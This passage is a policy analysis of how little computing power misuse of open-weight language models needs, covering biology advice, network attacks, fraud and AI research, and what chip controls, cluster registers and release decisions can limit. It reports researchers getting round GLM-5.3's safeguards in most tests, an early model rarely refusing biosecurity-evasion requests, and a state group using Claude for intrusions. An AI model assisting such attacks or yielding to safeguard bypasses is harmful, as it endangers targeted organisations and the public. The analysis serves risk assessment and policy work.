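One slow copy of a model is enough to give one person dangerous advice, and one gaming card can carry on tens of thousands of fraudulent conversations a day. A dozen attempts to break into a small, poorly defended network would take 24 old chips about a day. Automated AI research needs a large fleet of chips because its agents also have to run experiments.

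The figures in the table are rough estimates based on published tests.

| Use | One unit of work | Hardware | Acceptable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to one person | up to 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks | one MacBook for 11 hours | minutes per answer |
| Attack on a small simulated network | 100 million tokens, nearly all of them reused input | about 40 A100-hours per attempt | hours or days if nobody is watching |
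| Fraud or persuasion | about 3,000 output tokens per conversation | one RTX 3090 for 43,000 conversations a day | seconds in a chat, hours by email |
| AI research | one eight-hour attempt at a problem | up to 170 A100-hours | days or weeks, unless rivals are faster |

### Advice to one person

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recorded how much novices used chatbots while learning laboratory work. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. Even if all of them were output tokens, a MacBook running DeepSeek V4-Flash at 36 tokens per second could have generated them in about 11 hours.

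Users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes over a four-hour session. The H100 cluster that ran Kimi K3 at only 5.8 tokens per second generates about 3,500 tokens in ten minutes, so it could have kept up as long as the model didn't reason at length before each answer.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the trial to find out whether chatbots help beginners succeed in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

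Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. The differences on individual tasks weren't significant either, though the chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with chatbots and 55.3% without. The chatbot group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

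The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have been able to spot the mistakes. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success because so few people finished, so it can't rule out a substantial benefit. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps.

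The trial provides little evidence about late-2026 models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open-weight model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released several months after the trial. So anyone can now download a model that is probably better than those the novices used. People have also had more practice with chatbots. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

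Only another laboratory trial could show how much the newer models help. Higher benchmark scores can't show this, because the mid-2025 models already had high scores. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models had far surpassed PhD-level experts on some kinds of biological and chemical knowledge. The headline of Transformer's article, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, is more worrying than the trial's results.

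Official biology results for open-weight models are even more limited. CAISI tested how readily and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions, but not whether its answers are correct. The model answered more of the questions than the US models did and fewer than other Chinese models did.

A developer can correct a weak safeguard in a model it hosts, but not in copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with its separate filters off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them.

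### Sustained cyber operations

The official cyber tests are more informative because a model can carry out the whole task itself. One, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Models may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

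A model writes far fewer than 100 million tokens in such an attempt, because an agent keeps rereading its own history. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For these models, Anthropic charges $0.50 per million tokens of reused input and $25 per million tokens of output. At those prices, a 100-million-token run that costs $85 can include at most about 1.4 million output tokens.

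If K3 generates as much text, one attempt would take about 20 hours at the 19 tokens per second estimated earlier for K3.1 Pro on A100s. Twelve agents could share 24 chips, so each attempt would use about 40 A100-hours. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, at least one of the twelve would succeed 72% of the time. But the 10% comes from one success in ten attempts, so the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

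A larger fleet mainly allows more attempts and more targets. It may also allow longer attempts. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that low-budget tests can underestimate what a model can do. But extra tokens don't always help, and in AISI's test GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11.

A model that succeeds in the simulation might still fail against a well-defended company. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, its designers included a way through, and the attacker starts with access. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Slow chips would often be good enough for such attacks, but too slow against defenders who respond within minutes.

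The next major open-weight release, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was more capable. Z.ai trained it to find and exploit security flaws, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen safety controls. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. In other tests, however, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would make it less dependable for attackers too.

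Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* reports a more practical test by Epoch AI. Developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. If rented A100s cost five times as much per token, as estimated for V4-Flash, developing each attack would take 24 of them two and a half to seven days. That might still be fast enough, depending on how soon users get the update.

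### Fraud and persuasion

Small models may be good enough for persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people and 19 language models. Prompting and training for persuasion mattered more than model size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger closed model.

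An RTX 3090 has enough arithmetic capacity to generate about 4,400 tokens per second with a model of that size. At a third of that speed, it would generate 130 million tokens a day, enough for 43,000 conversations in which the model writes ten messages of about 220 words each.

Few fraudsters could find that many people to talk to. The participants in the experiments had agreed to take part. A fraudster needs contact details, accounts that platforms haven't blocked, and a way to collect money without the bank stopping it, and more chips don't help with any of these.

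### Automated AI research

In 2024, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a set of research engineering problems called RE-Bench. Each attempt lasts eight hours and can use up to six H100s for experiments, for a maximum of 48 H100-hours, or about 150 A100-hours if arithmetic limits the speed. Running K3.1 Pro as the agent for those eight hours would take only about 16 A100-hours.

A fleet can support fewer agents if they also run experiments. For example, 10,000 A100s could serve about 4,000 K3.1 Pro agents, but fewer than 400 if each agent also had the equivalent of six H100s for experiments.

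Real research often needs much larger experiments. Training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* from scratch would take about 68,000 A100-hours, or more than eight hours on 8,000 of those chips. A research programme needs many such runs, and agents have to wait for one result before they can plan the next experiment. Newer chips have a large advantage in such training. An owner of old chips could still do useful work on small models, but would struggle to keep up with a company that has hundreds of thousands of new ones.

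### Documented cases

The best-documented cyberattacks with language models used hosted services. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, though some of the passwords it reported finding were invalid. Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts.

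Attackers have also used open-weight models through someone else's servers. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that sent requests to one of Alibaba's Qwen models through Hugging Face. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The host could have cut off access, which it could not do if the attackers ran the model on their own machine.

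A month later, the security company ESET found ransomware designed to use a locally run copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

The clearest evidence of offenders running open-weight models themselves concerns image models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove online child sexual abuse material, confirmed that almost 3,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum were illegal. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make unlimited images offline, where nobody could detect it. These models run on a single gaming graphics card, so hardware was no barrier.

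Few similar cases have been reported with language models, but this is only weak evidence that they don't happen. Companies can find misuse of their own services in their records, but they can't see how people use a model they have downloaded. Investigators may recover the malicious code after an attack without learning which model wrote it. However, offenders may prefer hosted models, which are usually stronger and need no equipment, as long as they can avoid being blocked.

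### Does access to a capable model lead to harm?

The argument that hardware is no barrier rests on the small amounts of computing described above. Many people already own enough for advice, fraud or a few cyber agents, and others can rent chips. Removing a model's refusals takes little more computing and is sometimes unnecessary. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tests of exploit development. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai.

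Sceptics reply that an offender needs more than access to a model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in early autumn 2026 that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month with little public evidence of major harm. A wave of critical software flaws then became public in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly stood by the earlier view but was more nervous about it. Lambert pointed out that even the Firefox attack works only if someone visits a malicious website that the attacker has set up.

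October's events don't clearly favour either side. A rise in published flaws can mean that attackers, defenders or both are finding more of them. A month or two is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, but that is a judgement about the future.

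The sceptics' argument is strongest for biology, where a person still has to get materials and do delicate work by hand. It is weaker for hacking, because novices mainly lack skill, which models can increasingly provide. Hackers still have to avoid detection, which is especially hard when they attack many organisations.

### Defenders with the same models and newer chips

Defenders usually get the best models first. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry estimated a similar lag for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Defenders have roughly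 that long to prepare before similar abilities become available without restrictions.

Open weights help defenders too. A hospital or bank can search its own code for flaws without sending the code to another company, and newer chips make the search faster. K3 reached 331 tokens per second on eight GB300s. At that speed, writing 1.4 million tokens would take 70 minutes, compared with 20 hours for an agent on the shared A100s.

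This speed doesn't help with the slowest part of the defence, which comes after a flaw is found. Developers have to write and test a fix, and then millions of users have to install it. Many small organisations have no security staff and run old software that nobody updates. These organisations are also the targets most like the weakly defended network that K3 broke into.

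## What controls on new chips can limit once weights are public

A developer trains a model once, usually on recent chips, and anyone can then run the released weights on whatever chips they have. Each release therefore makes existing chips more useful, including those that no tracking rule covers. People who see the weights as the main risk conclude that controls on new chips come too late. Others argue that new chips still determine how many copies run, how fast they run and who can train the next model.

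### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Comparisons between two individual models are less exact. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But the plausible range for each score spans about 11 points, so the two models might be equally capable.

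In the first half of 2026, open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, and sometimes its questions end up in the training data. Part of the difference may come from how the private tests are run, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

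Even with open-weight models ten months behind closed ones, the owner of an old server could download a model in December 2026 that is roughly as capable as the best closed models were in February 2026.

### Falling costs

Capable models are also getting cheaper to run. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

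Owners of old chips get only part of this saving, because some of it comes from newer hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that pace, hardware would account for a factor of 1.4 per year, and better models, software and pricing for the remaining factor of nine. Hardware's share could be larger, since low-precision number formats, which older accelerators lack, have provided a further gain of up to tenfold over time. Still, most of the saving probably comes from models and software. For example, a new model that fits on one gaming card can match a much larger one from the year before.

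### Who gets a new ability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown wanted to know whether falling costs let small groups catch up with the largest developers. Their model links the money spent on training to the result in two steps:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h turns money into computing operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Both improve over time. This makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also lets the same budget buy a better model, which helps the largest developers too (the performance effect).

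For example, suppose training a model with a new ability costs $100 million at first, and training efficiency triples every year. A company with $10 million could train a model with that ability after about two years, and a research group with $10,000 could do so after more than eight. By then, the original developer's $100 million would buy as much training as $1 trillion did at the start, so the developer would have discovered newer abilities long before the small group reached the old one. In practice, large developers also increase their budgets, which widens their lead.

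The lead matters less on tasks where extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Persuasion may be approaching a similar limit, since a small model trained to persuade can match a much larger one.

This model at first assumes that people can use only AI systems they train themselves. If a developer releases the weights of its $100 million system, the research group gets the system that day instead of waiting until it can train its own, and the developer can't take it back.

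Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Society can prepare defences between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread, but that period is short if a comparable open-weight model follows four to ten months later. In some fields, possibly including biotechnology, even having a better model may not be enough to defend effectively.

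### What still depends on new chips

The largest open-weight models are becoming too big for a single older server. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-V3 from 2024 fits on one server with eight A100s, but Kimi K3, about four times as large at 2.8 trillion parameters, needs three such servers. If the largest models quadrupled in size again, the weights alone would fill about ten servers. Owners of one or two old servers would then have to use smaller models, which are also improving but usually trail the largest.

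New chips also make large-scale use cheaper, and even 10,000 A100s are a tiny part of the world's AI computing power. Controls on new chips could therefore stop someone from running millions of capable agents, even if they can't stop them from running a few thousand.

Chip controls may have their most important effect on old chips indirectly, by slowing the developers who release weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The newsletter considers three ways to make up for such a gap:

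- Inventing better methods. This probably favours the leaders, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computing. AI companies spend more on experiments than on final training runs.
- Copying the leaders' methods. This helps, but the leaders can copy published methods too. A new training run may also take three months, during which the leaders keep improving.
- Training on the outputs of the leaders' models, often called distillation. This could reduce the computing needed several-fold, though the evidence is patchy and the gains vary greatly between benchmarks.

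Epoch AI tentatively concludes that these methods together probably can't make up for a tenfold gap. If chip controls widened the gap further, the later open-weight models that owners of old chips could download would probably be weaker than they would otherwise have been.

### Models trained with under 10²⁶ operations

Training a strong model takes less computing than many outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and credited this to rapid progress in algorithms.

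At 30% of their peak rate, 100,000 A100s would take about four months to do 10²⁶ operations, if someone could connect that many. At the same 30%, 50,000 H100s would take about 11 weeks, and that number is only about 1% of the H100s and H200s sold by October 2025. Untracked newer chips could therefore supply many training runs of this size.

Open-weight models have needed even less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that eight of them, released between May 2025 and January 2026, each took between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The highest estimate is for Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly above xAI's Grok 4 on the Capabilities Index with about an 86th of the training compute, though the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative. Repeating K2.5's training on 10,000 well-connected A100s would take about ten weeks at 30% of their peak rate, or six months at the 11.7% that a less experienced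 team might reach. The experiments needed to find a working method would take much more computing time, and the team would also need the training data.

These figures have started a debate about agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN argues that smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous models, or perhaps already can. The user 2001zhaozhao adds in a reply that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

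Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replies that it depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities take. The claim is about "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that matching it with 2026 methods would still take about 10²⁶. If that is right, monitoring the largest clusters would cover the most capable models for now, but the margin would shrink as methods improve.

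### If open releases stopped

The owner of an old fleet would keep every model they had already downloaded. Those models would fall further behind the best closed models each month, which would give an advantage to defenders with access to the closed models. The downloaded models would lose value fastest in hacking, where defenders keep fixing flaws, and probably much more slowly in fraud.

The owner could still improve the models in three ways, one of which is more reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Later training can evidently add a lot without a new base model. Older chips can run this kind of training, but Anthropic also had expertise and data that most owners lack.

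Developers can also distill hosted models by training their own models on the outputs. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model. Training a model of R1's size on that many tokens would take about 2,600 A100-hours, or 20 hours on the 135 A100s that can hold it for training. Smaller models learn less this way. On AIME problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Companies could make distillation harder by offering their strongest models only to selected customers.

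Finally, a large fleet could train a new model using published methods and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 to measure how much each had improved. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, they reduced it 44-fold, which is nearly a halving every year. Old chips could still benefit from these gains if developers kept their weights private but continued to publish data and methods. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and training Kimi K2.5 took over 500,000 times as many, so the gains might differ at full scale.

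If open releases ended, old fleets would therefore keep improving, but considerably more slowly. Small owners would lose the most, because they can download a new model but can't train one.

### Tracking and locating new chips

The main US proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling to China. The original version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), was introduced in May and would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require a way of verifying a chip's location before export. U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, extended the deadline to one year.

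The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote.

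Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to check chips' locations: inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips, known as pings. One way to use pings is to time a chip's reply to a server at a known location. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The Semiconductor Industry Association called a bill's requirements for tracking chips "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement them.

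The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but supporters want to include it in the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) cited a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China.

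*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a non-lawyer, quotes the version of the bill that the committee passed in March. The bill applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. By that wording, a chip already in a foreign data centre would be exempt as long as it stays there and keeps the same owner. A chip that never leaves the United States would also be exempt.

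The rule could apply to some older chips when they are resold abroad, if the final definition of covered chips includes them. They wouldn't necessarily need new circuits, because the March version also accepts periodic on-site audits. Rehman warns that owners who know when an audit is coming could move smuggled chips in or out beforehand. The bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

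The first requirements could take until December 2027 even if the bill passed immediately, and Rehman calculates that stronger ones could take about four years. Every chip sold and installed in the meantime would add to the stock of untracked chips. Many of those chips would still be working in the early 2030s if they last five years on average, as Epoch AI assumes.

### Registering existing clusters

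Controlling chips that have already been sold requires rules for their owners. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all the computing it uses, including the chip type, user, model and purpose, and publish a summary. The log would cover old chips as well as new ones.

Dean and Larsen propose a way for outsiders to verify that a company has slowed its development of more capable models. In one example, the share of computing spent on such research falls from 66% to 20%. They argue that companies could cheat under the basic version, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. The proposal covers AI companies' own computing, so it would not apply to a criminal group or a private owner running downloaded weights.

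A register of all large clusters would cover more owners, but its effect would depend on the size at which registration becomes mandatory. The next table gives approximate cluster sizes for different uses, based on 80 GB A100s.

| Use | A100s |
|---|---|
| Running one copy of DeepSeek V4-Flash | 4 |
| Running one copy of Kimi K3 | 24 |
| Retraining all of DeepSeek-R1's parameters | 135 |
| Repeating R1's reinforcement learning in about a month | 512 |
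| Training a model like Kimi K2.5 from scratch in ten weeks | 10,000 |

A threshold of 1,000 chips would cover only the last row. Lowering it to 24 would include many universities and small companies but still miss setups running V4-Flash. An owner could also stay below the threshold by spreading chips across many buildings, since copies of a model work independently. Spreading chips out wouldn't work for training from scratch, which needs fast links between all the chips. A register is therefore better for finding large training runs than for finding people who run models.

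A cap on cluster size would have the same gaps. It could force an owner to split up a large training cluster, but together the smaller clusters could still run as many agents as before.

Some rules instead depend on how much computing was used to train a model. Anthropic originally supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵, because the higher threshold could miss capable models. All eight open-weight models in Epoch AI's estimates would fall below even the lower threshold. These rules also place duties on the developer, not on people who later run the model on their own chips.

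### Decisions to release weights

A developer can prevent all these uses of a new model by offering it only through its own service. It can also delay publishing the weights to do more testing, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, or remove some abilities first, as Moonshot AI tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Companies often change their minds about open releases. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for them in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next models closed at first and release open versions "eventually". Epoch AI also saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed models. Baidu had moved towards open ones after the success of DeepSeek-R1. One company's decision to keep a model closed makes little difference to owners of old chips if a competitor soon releases the weights of a similar model. It also doesn't affect weights that are already public, and thieves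 might still steal the closed model's weights.

Government policy could affect many developers at once, and China's matters most here because Chinese companies release most of the largest open-weight models. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

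The draft would let people keep using Chinese models they have already downloaded. It would also let foreigners keep using restricted models through websites, apps and APIs, so they could still collect outputs for distillation. If the ministry routinely approved future open releases, little would change for old chips. If it refused licences for the strongest models, it could cut off the main source of improvements for old chips outside China.
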